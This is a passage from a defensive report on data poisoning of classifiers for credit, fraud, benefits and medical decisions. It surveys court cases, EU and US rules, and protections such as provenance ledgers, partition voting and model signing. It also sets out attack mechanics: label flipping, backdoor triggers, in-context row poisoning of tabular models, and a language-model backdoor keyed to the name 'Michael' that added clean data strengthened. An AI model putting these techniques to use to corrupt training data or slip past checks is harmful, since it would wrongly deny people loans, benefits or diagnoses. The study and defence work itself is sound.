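From 2002, the US credit agency TransUnion sold an alert that warned lenders when a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people with whom American companies may not do business. The software compared only first and last names. In 2005, it wrongly flagged Sandra Cortez when she was buying a car. She sued and won, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding against the company in *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010). TransUnion was still matching names alone in 2011, when a California dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because the alert appeared on his credit report. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried similar alerts, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. An appeals court reduced this to about $40 million.

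In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that most of the 8,185 people in the class action could not sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent businesses alerts about 1,853 of them during the seven months the case covered, and the Court held that this had harmed them. The alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. The parties later settled for $9 million.

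The alerts resemble the fraud flags that banks share, since one company refused a customer because of another company's weak match. The fault in the alerts was easier to find than a fault in a poisoned score. TransUnion could have compared dates of birth, and Ramirez learned about the alert on the day it kept him from buying the car. A borrower whose application fails because of a poisoned score may hear only that the score was too low. The ruling would also limit claims after a poisoning attack in the United States. A person with a false flag in a company's database may have no federal claim for damages until the company passes the flag on or it harms them in some other concrete way.

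## What do current rules require?

The remedies in Michigan, the Horizon cases and Massachusetts all came after the harm. Few rules require an organisation to protect a classifier against poisoning. The EU's AI Act does so explicitly, but this duty does not start until December 2027 and will not cover a bank's fraud model. Most other rules either protect data against unauthorised changes in general or treat a bad model as an honest mistake.

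### The EU duty to guard against poisoning

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the "provider" of a "high-risk" system. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is a provider, but one that buys a model is usually only a "deployer" with lighter duties, so it depends heavily on its supplier's precautions.

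Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their outputs or performance. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks including data poisoning (manipulating the training data), model poisoning (manipulating pre-trained components) and evasion.

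The Act requires these measures "where appropriate", and they must suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider therefore does not have to prove that its model contains no backdoor, and for some models no practical test could prove this. A provider could take sensible precautions, comply with the Act and still sell a poisoned model.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a hacker better than it fits a dishonest claims handler or a fraudster who makes ordinary payments and waits for the bank to learn from them. The sentence about poisoning doesn't repeat the phrase, so a regulator could reasonably expect protection against insiders too. The Act gives less protection against a dishonest provider, such as the fictional Snoogle, because providers of most stand-alone systems assess their own compliance.

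Other articles deal with error but could also help against attackers. Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn in use and requires providers to limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The attacker in the Italian bank simulation exploited this kind of feedback loop. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a model that its owner retrains every two weeks "continues to learn" or is a series of new models.

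Article 10 requires providers to manage the collection, origin and labelling of their data, and to make the data as free of errors as possible. They must describe all this in technical documentation and keep that documentation for ten years. Investigators could use it to trace a batch of bad labels to its source. But the documentation only has to describe the training data, and the Act sets no period for keeping the data itself. Providers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, so they could lawfully delete the earliest ones before anyone noticed the kind of slow attack that Abtahi and colleagues describe.

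### Which decisions count as high-risk?

The Act classifies systems by their intended use. Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in themselves, and Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys.

The first list includes models that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, but not models for lending to companies. Providers can exempt some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not systems that profile people, such as consumer credit models.

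The same entry excludes systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The provider of a model that refuses loans must therefore protect it against poisoning, but the Act places no such duty on the provider of a model that freezes accounts for suspected fraud. The exclusion saves banks some paperwork on a useful tool, but criminals have a direct interest in corrupting fraud models and can add to the training data by making ordinary payments.

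It is unclear how far the exclusion goes, a question the law firm DLA Piper (2026) raises for the financial sector in its analysis of the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems. If a vendor sells one score that lenders use both to spot false identities and to judge whether an applicant will repay, the second use should bring it within the credit entry. DLA Piper also warns that companies selling general-purpose AI may not avoid high-risk status just by prohibiting such uses in their terms of service.

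The entry on public benefits covers systems that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and it does not contain the exclusion. A model used to withdraw benefits over suspected fraud therefore appears to be high-risk. It is less clear whether a model that only selects claims for an official to review is high-risk too.

Life and health insurance have their own entry for risk assessment and pricing. William Fry, another law firm, notes that this entry has no exclusion for fraud detection, so a pricing model stays high-risk even if it also looks for fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system. The firm adds that the entry does not cover systems used solely for claims management. A private insurer's model that only recommends refusing payment for treatment may therefore not be subject to the duty, even though wrongly refusing payment can do more harm than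 setting the wrong premium.

In security, the list includes live facial recognition, police profiling of suspects, and systems that assess the risk posed by travellers. It excludes checks that a person is who they claim to be, such as comparing a selfie with a passport. Malware detectors and spam filters are not on the list. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security.

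Whether a staff monitoring system counts as high-risk can depend on the owner's stated purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating workers' behaviour, which is high-risk. The next paragraph excludes systems used "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets. An anomaly detector that looks for data theft could fit either description. If the employer also uses its alerts to judge staff or decide whom to dismiss, the argument for excluding it becomes weak.

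Medical software usually becomes high-risk through the second list. To qualify, it must be a regulated device or a safety component of one, and it must need an outside body's assessment before sale. Most software that informs a diagnosis meets both conditions. Emergency triage systems are also on the first list.

### When the EU duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for the stand-alone systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The regulation came from the same package of proposals as the suggested changes to GDPR Article 22, but it is already law. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan for another extension.

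Older systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. The version adopted by the Council of the EU (2026) applies to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A lender that puts a credit model into service in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting the new duties. It is unclear from the regulation whether routine retraining on fresh data counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, an exempt model could be retrained on poisoned data for years and stay exempt.

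Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design never changes. AI in the EU's large shared border and police databases must generally comply by the end of that year.

Medical devices remain subject to the Act's full requirements. The 2026 regulation moved only machinery to Section B of Annex I, where product law largely replaces those requirements. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices there too, in a separate revision of the device rules.

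Patients could still lose some of this protection. By August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit for products covered by other laws that give equal or better protection. EU medical device law requires manufacturers to manage information security but doesn't mention poisoned training data, so the duty in Article 15(5) should remain if the Commission compares the laws strictly.

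### The missing cybersecurity standard

Providers also lack an agreed way to show that they have done enough. The Act relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching legal requirement.

The 2026 regulation gives "delayed preparation of standards" as a reason for postponing the duties. The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was among those delayed. Without it, two providers could take very different precautions against poisoning and both believe they comply.

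A high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products. According to the AI Act's preamble, the risk assessment for this route should consider data poisoning. But banks can't use this route for models they build only for themselves, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products on the market. Nor can it be used for medical devices, which are exempt because they have their own law.

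### US medical devices

In January 2025, the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software that lists data poisoning among the threats manufacturers should consider and gives false medical diagnosis as a possible result. The draft recommends that manufacturers explain where their data came from and how they kept test data separate from training data.

The FDA document was still a draft in early 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, although a manufacturer that ignores FDA guidance may face more questions and a slower review.

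The binding duty is in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Since March 2023, it has applied to new applications for "cyber devices", which are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must:

- submit a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses after sale
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates
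- provide a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones

Section 524B does not mention training data. A hospital should be able to find a vulnerable software library in the component list, but the list may not show which images were used to train the model or who labelled them. The section does not cover devices that the FDA authorised before March 2023 unless the manufacturer changes them enough to need a new application.

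In February 2026, the FDA reissued its guidance on device cybersecurity to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems. The guidance recommends that manufacturers model possible threats, test their defences and protect the integrity of code and data. A careful manufacturer could apply all of this to its training data. But the guidance is written for devices in general, so a manufacturer could also focus on the finished device and pay little attention to how it trained the model.

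The FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to an AI device. The manufacturer can then update the model within that plan, for example by retraining it, without a new application. This lets patients benefit from improvements sooner, but if the data used for an update is poisoned, the manufacturer's own tests may be the only check before hospitals receive it.

### US bank guidance on model risk

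American bank regulators have detailed guidance on how models go wrong, but it does not cover attacks. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the model risk guidance in place since 2011. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It describes three parts of validation:

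- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design of the model, including its assumptions and the choice of data.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** looks for a decline in performance as customers, products or markets change.

All three checks can expose a crude attack. For example, a claims handler who flipped thousands of labels might damage the model enough for outcomes analysis to reveal it. A backdoor would probably pass all three. Staff who mistake poisoning for drift and retrain the model on data from the same source will keep the attack going, even though they followed the guidance.

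SR 26-2 also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. This helps against an insider who developed the model, as long as the reviewers examine the data as well as the results. Under SR 26-2, banks should also assess their models together, because several may rely on the same data. An attacker who poisons one shared source could corrupt every model that uses it.

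The guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold their models' code, data or methods. It still expects a bank that buys a model to understand its design and development data, validate it and monitor its results. It does not explain how a bank can assess data it isn't allowed to see, and accuracy tests alone would not expose a supplier like Snoogle.

The full text of SR 26-2 never mentions attackers, tampering or security. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a wrongly refused customer matters mainly if the refusal eventually costs money. The 2011 guidance was slightly better on security. Unlike SR 26-2, it advised banks to let only approved people alter a model's code and to log every change.

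The guidance covers conventional AI classifiers, including most fraud and credit models. It excludes simple rule-based software, so it would not cover a bank's version of Michigan's MiDAS system. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, although the agencies still expect banks to control both.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies write that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act if poorly managed model risk leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice. A bank could therefore still face enforcement if it lost heavily through a neglected model, but probably not for failing to check for poisoning if it had suffered no visible loss.

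The replacement also removed more specific advice. The OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and the 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, which could lead to guidance on attacks.

### Security laws that cover banks

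Other rules fill part of this gap. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, US bank regulators require every bank to have a written security programme for customer information. The bank must assess foreseeable internal and external threats that could lead to the misuse, alteration or destruction of that information. It must also consider controls such as restricted access and divided responsibilities, and require its service providers to take suitable precautions. Unlike SR 26-2, these standards are binding.

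The standards clearly apply to an employee who secretly changes repayment records to poison a credit model, because the employee has altered customer information. They apply less clearly to a vendor that hides a backdoor in the model's parameters, because parameters are not customer records. They hardly apply to the most accessible kind of poisoning, in which a fraudster sends payments and lets the bank mislabel them, because nobody has altered a record without permission.

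US banks must also notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. An incident qualifies if it has caused, or is likely to cause, a major disruption to services or business, or a threat to financial stability. Fifty fraudulent payments that passed through a backdoor would probably not qualify.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. It requires them to protect the authenticity and integrity of their data, look for unusual activity in their systems and test their defences. DORA matters most for fraud models because it applies whether or not the AI Act treats a system as high-risk.

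DORA also has stronger rules on suppliers than SR 26-2. When a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the financial company rights of access, inspection and audit. A bank could use these rights to ask how a vendor collected its training data and who could change the model. DORA's list of financial companies does not include consumer credit agencies such as SCHUFA, so it may affect them only as suppliers to banks.

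Under DORA, financial companies must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. But DORA defines an incident as something that compromises the security of a company's systems. That definition, like the American rules, is a poor fit for poison that arrives in genuine transactions.

### Who pays for tampering by a third party?

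A person harmed by a poisoned model may be unable to find the attacker or recover anything from them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could allow a claim against the manufacturer instead. It expressly treats software as a product, and the injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

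Claimants must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements. If the manufacturer breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Once the AI Act applies to medical devices, a patient could rely on this presumption if the manufacturer failed to protect the training data.

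Suppose a manufacturer leaves its training images where outsiders can change them, and an attacker plants a backdoor that makes the classifier miss tumours. A patient's cancer goes untreated for a year, causing an injury that warrants €100,000 in compensation. Under Article 13 of the directive, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced even though the attacker also contributed to the harm. The patient can claim the full €100,000 from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover it from the attacker. Without this rule, the manufacturer could reduce its liability by blaming an attacker whom the patient cannot trace.

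The manufacturer can still argue that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but this defence fails if the defect came from software or updates under its control. It can also argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That could matter for the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable under certain assumptions. This second defence depends on whether the defect itself was discoverable, even if a patient can show that the danger had been public knowledge since 2022. Member states may exclude it.

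A refused borrower is in a different position, because the directive compensates individuals only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

A lost loan, a higher interest rate and a few weeks without access to a bank account are purely financial losses. Under the directive's preamble, such losses, and discrimination, do not by themselves create liability. The lender's corrupted training data isn't compensable damage either, because the lender uses it professionally. A borrower who developed a recognised psychiatric illness after a wrongful refusal might have a claim for personal injury, but would have to prove that the refusal caused the illness.

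Borrowers must therefore rely on contract, discrimination or data protection law. The GDPR allows compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by violations of its rules, including the duty to keep personal data secure. The borrower would have to show that the lender or credit agency broke these rules, since an attack doesn't prove that its security was inadequate. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made evidence easier to obtain in fault-based claims, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

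### Duties and gaps by sector

| Decision | Rule that mentions poisoning | Other main security duties | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing a bank account for suspected fraud | None in the AI Act's high-risk duties | DORA in the EU; customer-information standards in the US | Poison that enters through ordinary payments |
| Withdrawing a public benefit | AI Act, from 2 December 2027; by 2 August 2030 for systems already in use | GDPR security duties in the EU | Unclear coverage of models that only select cases for review |
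| Refusing or pricing consumer credit | AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | DORA in the EU; customer-information standards in the US | Older models may be exempt; no product liability for a refused loan |
| Police face recognition and border risk scoring | AI Act, from 2 December 2027, with later dates for many existing public systems | GDPR or the EU's police data directive | National security uses are excluded |
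| Investigating staff | AI Act, from 2 December 2027, if the system evaluates workers | GDPR security duties in the EU | Systems used only to protect company assets may be exempt |
| Diagnosing a patient | AI Act, from 2 August 2028; FDA draft guidance of January 2025 | EU medical device law; section 524B in the US | The Commission may limit the AI Act's duties; the FDA guidance is not binding |
| Refusing health insurance payment | AI Act for risk assessment and pricing, from 2 December 2027 | DORA for EU insurers | Models used only to manage claims may be exempt |

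## How can the training data and the model be protected?

Organisations can do much more than these rules require, and some of the most useful measures are ordinary security work done before training. NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and cites an impossibility proof for defences against attacks on subpopulations. It suggests access controls and provenance records alongside more specialised defences.

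### Records and access

A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and who has changed it since. The NSA guidance recommends a ledger that staff can add to but can't rewrite. Such ledgers usually rely on hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes its hash. Each ledger entry contains the hash of the one before it, so an employee who alters an entry would also have to alter every later one. Under the guidance, staff also sign their changes with a digital key. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should stop the training and audit the data.

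Hashes also protect downloads. A publisher can record the hash of every picture in a public dataset, and users can discard any picture that no longer matches. This defeats an attacker who takes over an expired web address, but not one who poisoned the picture before the publisher recorded its hash.

A ledger can't show that the data is true. A claims handler with permission to label claims can sign a false label, and a fraudster's payment is recorded accurately because it really happened.

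Access control matters even more for newer models that use a table of labelled examples at every prediction. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two of these models on 30 public datasets, with tables of up to 2,400 rows. Replacing one random row with a wrongly labelled copy of the case awaiting a decision reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Replacing three rows reversed almost all of them. Copies with the correct label had almost no effect.

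The attack also worked on a conventional random forest, but only after the forest was trained on the false row. If a lender runs one of the newer models directly on its live database, an applicant with a friend on the staff could have a false row added before the decision and deleted afterwards. Alparslan therefore recommends that organisations restrict who can write to the table, make every prediction traceable to the rows behind it, and check those rows before the model makes a prediction. A search for duplicates would catch the exact copies in this experiment, but an attacker might get past it by changing a few values.

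### Second opinions, delays and caps

A second employee can approve labels independently, but checking every label is expensive. Suppose the second employee rechecks a random 5% of labels. If a dishonest handler has falsified 200 labels, the check will almost certainly catch at least one. If the handler has falsified only five, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that it will miss all five. Spot checks therefore work much better against mass falsification than against a small, targeted attack.

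Waiting before adding new cases to the training set allows time to find out their correct labels. If a bank's model misses 100 frauds, and customers report 60 of them within two weeks and 90 within two months, then 40 would enter the training set as legitimate payments after a two-week delay, but only 10 after a two-month delay. The delay also makes the model slower to learn. The bank could add confirmed frauds at once and delay only the payments it presumes legitimate, but then its most recent examples would all be frauds, and the model might start to treat anything new as suspicious. A delay also doesn't help if the fraudster controls both the paying and receiving accounts and nobody ever complains.

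Some training data comes from copies of Wikipedia, which are published at known times. An attacker can insert false material just before a copy is made, and it stays in the copy even if editors later remove it from the site. The NSA guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them.

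Caps limit how much one source can contribute. For a simple anomaly detector (discussed in the section on security monitoring), an attacker with 5% of the data can barely move the boundary of normal behaviour. A bank could similarly cap the number of training rows from any one customer, device or merchant, and the number of labels from any one analyst. But it is difficult to decide what counts as one source. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that organisations tend to buy sensors from only a few suppliers, so an attacker who finds one weakness can take over many devices with little extra effort. A cap on each device would not stop that attacker, although a cap on each supplier might.

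### A small trusted dataset

An organisation can have independent experts thoroughly check a small set of cases, then use that set to test models and clean other data. It should store the set separately and put different people in charge of it, because even slight contamination can ruin it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which one poisoned picture among 100 supposedly clean ones made a detector perform worse than chance. They also cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned pictures that had correct labels and small changes to their content. A quick look by a radiologist or fraud analyst is therefore not enough to show that a case can be trusted.

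One method uses verified poisoned examples as well as clean ones, and flags training pictures that resemble the poisoned examples more than the clean ones. Against attacks without a trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures in every test on one standard image set, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Even a handful of verified poisoned examples helped considerably, so an organisation that uncovers an attack should keep the poisoned records. An organisation that has never found poisoned data can't use the method fully. The tests covered only images.

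### Partition voting

A developer can also train in a way that limits the effect of any poison that gets through. The defence that Paladini and colleagues tested on bank fraud does this for one kind of attack, at the price of more false alarms. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, offer a mathematical guarantee against any kind of poisoned row:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training row to one of, say, 250 groups, using only the contents of that row.
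2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. Every new case goes to all 250 models, and the most common answer wins.

Adding or deleting one row changes only one group, so it can change only one vote. Suppose 180 models vote "fraud" and 70 vote "not fraud". If an attacker flips 54 of the "fraud" votes, "fraud" still wins by 126 to 124. A 55th flip produces a tie, which the attacker may win under some tie-break rules. The decision therefore survives at least 54 inserted or deleted rows. Altering a row counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the altered row may land in a different group, so the decision survives 27 altered rows.

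In general, the guarantee is the gap in votes between the top two answers, minus one if the runner-up would win a tie, then halved and rounded down. It also covers backdoors, so an application with a trigger gets the answer that the models would have given if nobody had poisoned the training data. That answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee concerns only the effect of the poison.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model trains on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. They also tested a version for cases where only the labels might be false. In that version, every model can use all the pictures but only its own group's labels.

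| Number of models | Accuracy, any row may be poisoned | Insertions or deletions withstood | Accuracy, only labels may be false | False labels withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | Not applicable | 89.0% | 392 |

The "withstood" columns show the largest attack at which at least half of the test pictures are still guaranteed the right answer. For general poisoning, using more models made the protection worse, because the individual models became too inaccurate to agree. The labels-only version did much better, and could suit a hospital that trusts its scans but not everyone who labels them.

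Computing time is less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, made each model smaller as the number of models grew. Training 16 small models on 1.28 million pictures took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large model. Classifying a picture was six to eight times slower, but still took only about two milliseconds.

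### Would partition voting work for a bank or hospital?

Fraud data poses two problems for partition voting. Fraud is rare, so dividing the roughly 4,800 frauds in the Italian simulation among 250 models would leave each with about 19. The rows also depend on one another. If the bank describes each payment partly by what the customer spent in the previous 14 days, one poisoned payment changes the description of later payments in other groups. The poisoned payment can then affect several votes, and the guarantee fails.

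*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition voting to connected data. It shows that records need not be independent, as long as changing one record can affect only one group. A bank could meet that condition by putting all of a customer's payments in the same group, provided no feature combined several customers' data. An attacker who controlled thirty customers, as in the Italian simulation, could then change at most thirty votes, however many payments they made. But the guarantee would cover only the training data, so the attacker could still make a fraud look normal by slowly changing the victim's spending history.

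The standard guarantee assumes that a single false label can flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many false labels each model can withstand. If it took five false labels to change each model's vote, an attacker who had to flip 55 votes would need 275. With robust models, splitting the training data among a few models gave stronger protection than splitting it among many. The calculation works only for very wide neural networks, so it does not yet apply to most models in use.

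There may be little room for a method fundamentally better than partition voting. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the conjecture is true and each model learns as efficiently as possible from its data.

The closest medical result uses a different approach, which calculates how far poisoned data could lower a model's overall accuracy. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies it to a model that separates normal eye scans from ones showing drusen, which are deposits under the retina. After some initial training, the model trained further on batches of 6,000 scans. An attacker would have to mislabel at least 600 scans per batch, or a fifth of those with drusen, to bring the guaranteed accuracy down to the level before this further training. The method gave much less assurance about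 backdoors. Even with no poisoned data, the guaranteed accuracy fell below 50% on scans with tiny changes.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The NSA guidance also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are few of them. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that adding clean data can have the opposite effect. They took a small network that could read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The training data also included normal pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

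The patch then made the network read almost any 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 as a 7, but it worked on only 9.8% of the other digits. When the team added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4, that figure rose to 60.5%. The clean data had spread the backdoor to digits the attacker never poisoned. When the team instead added 9,000 clean pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the figure fell to 6.2%.

The likely explanation is that in the poisoned pictures, the patch always appeared together with the shape of a low digit, so the network could not tell which of them meant "7". Clean pictures of the same shapes without the patch ruled out the shapes. The team expresses this in a simple statistical model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

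L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)).

The number of poisoned examples is p, the number of clean ones is n, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the attacker's behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), L is 0.03 when there are 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

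An experiment on a language model followed this pattern. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 5,000 lists of numbers that another model had written while instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the name Michael, and no list contained German. The model never answered in German. After the team added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, it gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael.

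The evidence comes from one small image classifier and two small language models, and the effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. This evidence does not justify avoiding clean data in general. But if a bank tests a supplier's dataset alone and finds it harmless, it should test the model again after mixing in its own records. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal each example's source before datasets are combined, though they have not tested this.

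### Robust aggregation in shared training

When hospitals train a model together, the central server normally averages their updates. Suppose four honest hospitals propose changing one parameter by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, and an attacker proposes 5.00. The average is 1.09, far from any honest hospital's proposal. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that extreme values can't dominate, such as the median, which is 0.12 here.

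The median gives less protection against an attacker who stays within the normal range. If the attacker proposes 0.13 instead of 5.00, the median is still 0.12, slightly above the 0.115 that the honest hospitals would have reached without the attacker. Small shifts can add up over many parameters and rounds of training. NIST reports that attackers can get around most of these rules by designing their updates to satisfy them. Limiting the size of updates or adding random noise helps somewhat but usually lowers accuracy. Abtahi and colleagues call robust aggregation inadequate against sophisticated attacks but list it as the main defence for shared training.

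A strict rule for rejecting unusual updates can also exclude honest hospitals with unusual patients. A children's hospital, for example, may send updates that differ from other hospitals', and the rule would discard information that only it can supply.

### Signatures and vendor checks

After training, the developer can sign the model file, and the bank's software can check the signature each time it loads the model. This standard software practice reliably detects any later change as long as the signing key stays secret. The signature should also cover the threshold and the code that prepares the data. Otherwise an employee could let frauds through by raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95, without changing the signed model.

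A dishonest vendor can sign a backdoored model, so a signature doesn't prove that a model is clean. The NSA guidance recommends that customers require vendors to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. This certification may help in a later lawsuit, but even an honest vendor can't rule out poison it hasn't found. Adapting the model to local data may not remove a backdoor either. NIST describes some backdoors that survive retraining of a network's last few layers.

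An auditor could do more by repeating the training. Levine and Feizi made their training exactly repeatable by sorting the rows and fixing the random numbers. If a vendor did the same and handed over its data and code, an auditor could check that the data and code produce the model on sale. The auditor could also retrain with new random numbers, which would block a backdoor that depends on rigged ones. Repeating the training would not reveal poison in the data, and few vendors are likely to share everything the auditor needs.

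### Comparing models and going back

A hospital can run several models on the same scans and look for disagreement. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the current model with its two previous versions and with other suppliers' models. If the suppliers' current models agree with each other but differ from the older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one supplier's model differs from all the others, the hospital should investigate that supplier. They call the scheme "unvalidated" and have not assessed its cost or clinical feasibility.

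Like accuracy tests, this scheme can miss backdoors with rare triggers. Expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, according to the same article. If two models disagreed on 4% of 100,000 scans a year, the hospital would have 4,000 disagreements, and 20 more from a backdoor would not stand out. A radiologist who reviewed all 4,000, or about 11 a day, might catch them, but the team wants staff to look for patterns instead, to avoid that workload. Comparison also fails if the older versions contain the same backdoor, or if several suppliers built their products on the same poisoned model.

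Once an organisation has found poisoned data, it can restore an earlier version of the model, if it kept one. To choose a safe version, it needs to know when the poisoned data first arrived. If the ledger shows that the first bad rows arrived on 3 May, for example, a model trained on 1 May is free of them. An old fraud model will miss newer kinds of fraud, so it can only be a temporary replacement.

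The lasting remedy is to remove the bad rows and retrain from parameters saved before those rows entered the training data. The organisation should also recheck labels that depended on the poisoned model's decisions, such as payments recorded as legitimate only because the model had passed them. Partition voting reduces the retraining needed, because 20 bad rows can affect at most 20 of 250 models, so at least 230 can stay as they are.

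### Which measures should come first?

The table ranks the measures by how completely they close the entry point they address.

| Rank | Entry point | Most useful measures | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes to stored data or a finished model | Hashes, signatures, restricted access | Someone who controls the signing keys |
| 2 | False labels from one employee | Separate approval, caps on each labeller, labels-only partition voting | A few false labels, or two employees working together |
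| 3 | Outside datasets | Hash checks, a trusted comparison set, tests after mixing | Poison that was there before publication |
| 4 | Ordinary use | Delays, caps on each source, partition voting | Frauds nobody reports, or attackers with many accounts |
| 5 | Shared training | Robust aggregation, limits on update size | Malicious updates that look normal |
| 6 | A vendor's model | Repeated training, comparison with other suppliers | A backdoor with a rare trigger |

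A bank might reasonably spend in a different order. Poisoning through ordinary use ranks fourth because the available measures can only limit it, but it is the easiest route for a criminal, so a fraud team should deal with it early.

Insiders remain dangerous when one person has several powers. An administrator who holds the signing keys and also runs the ledger can make a false history look genuine, so different people should do those jobs. Specialists are harder to guard against, because if only one pathologist in a hospital can recognise a rare cancer, the hospital would have to pay for an outside opinion to check that pathologist's labels.

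The largest remaining gap is protection against a dishonest vendor, who can control the data, code and random numbers used in training. NIST calls defending against this kind of attack "a critical open problem". A bank or hospital that can't inspect or repeat the training has to rely on the vendor's honesty, even if its own systems are secure.

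## How can a decision process limit the harm from a poisoned model?

A bank that has to trust its vendor to be honest can still control what happens after the model flags someone. The right response depends on how strong the evidence from a flag is, and that evidence is often weaker than it seems.

### What a flag is worth as evidence

Suppose 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, and a model catches 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 400 of the 500 fraudulent payments and 995 of the 99,500 legitimate ones, so about 29% of its 1,395 flags are correct.

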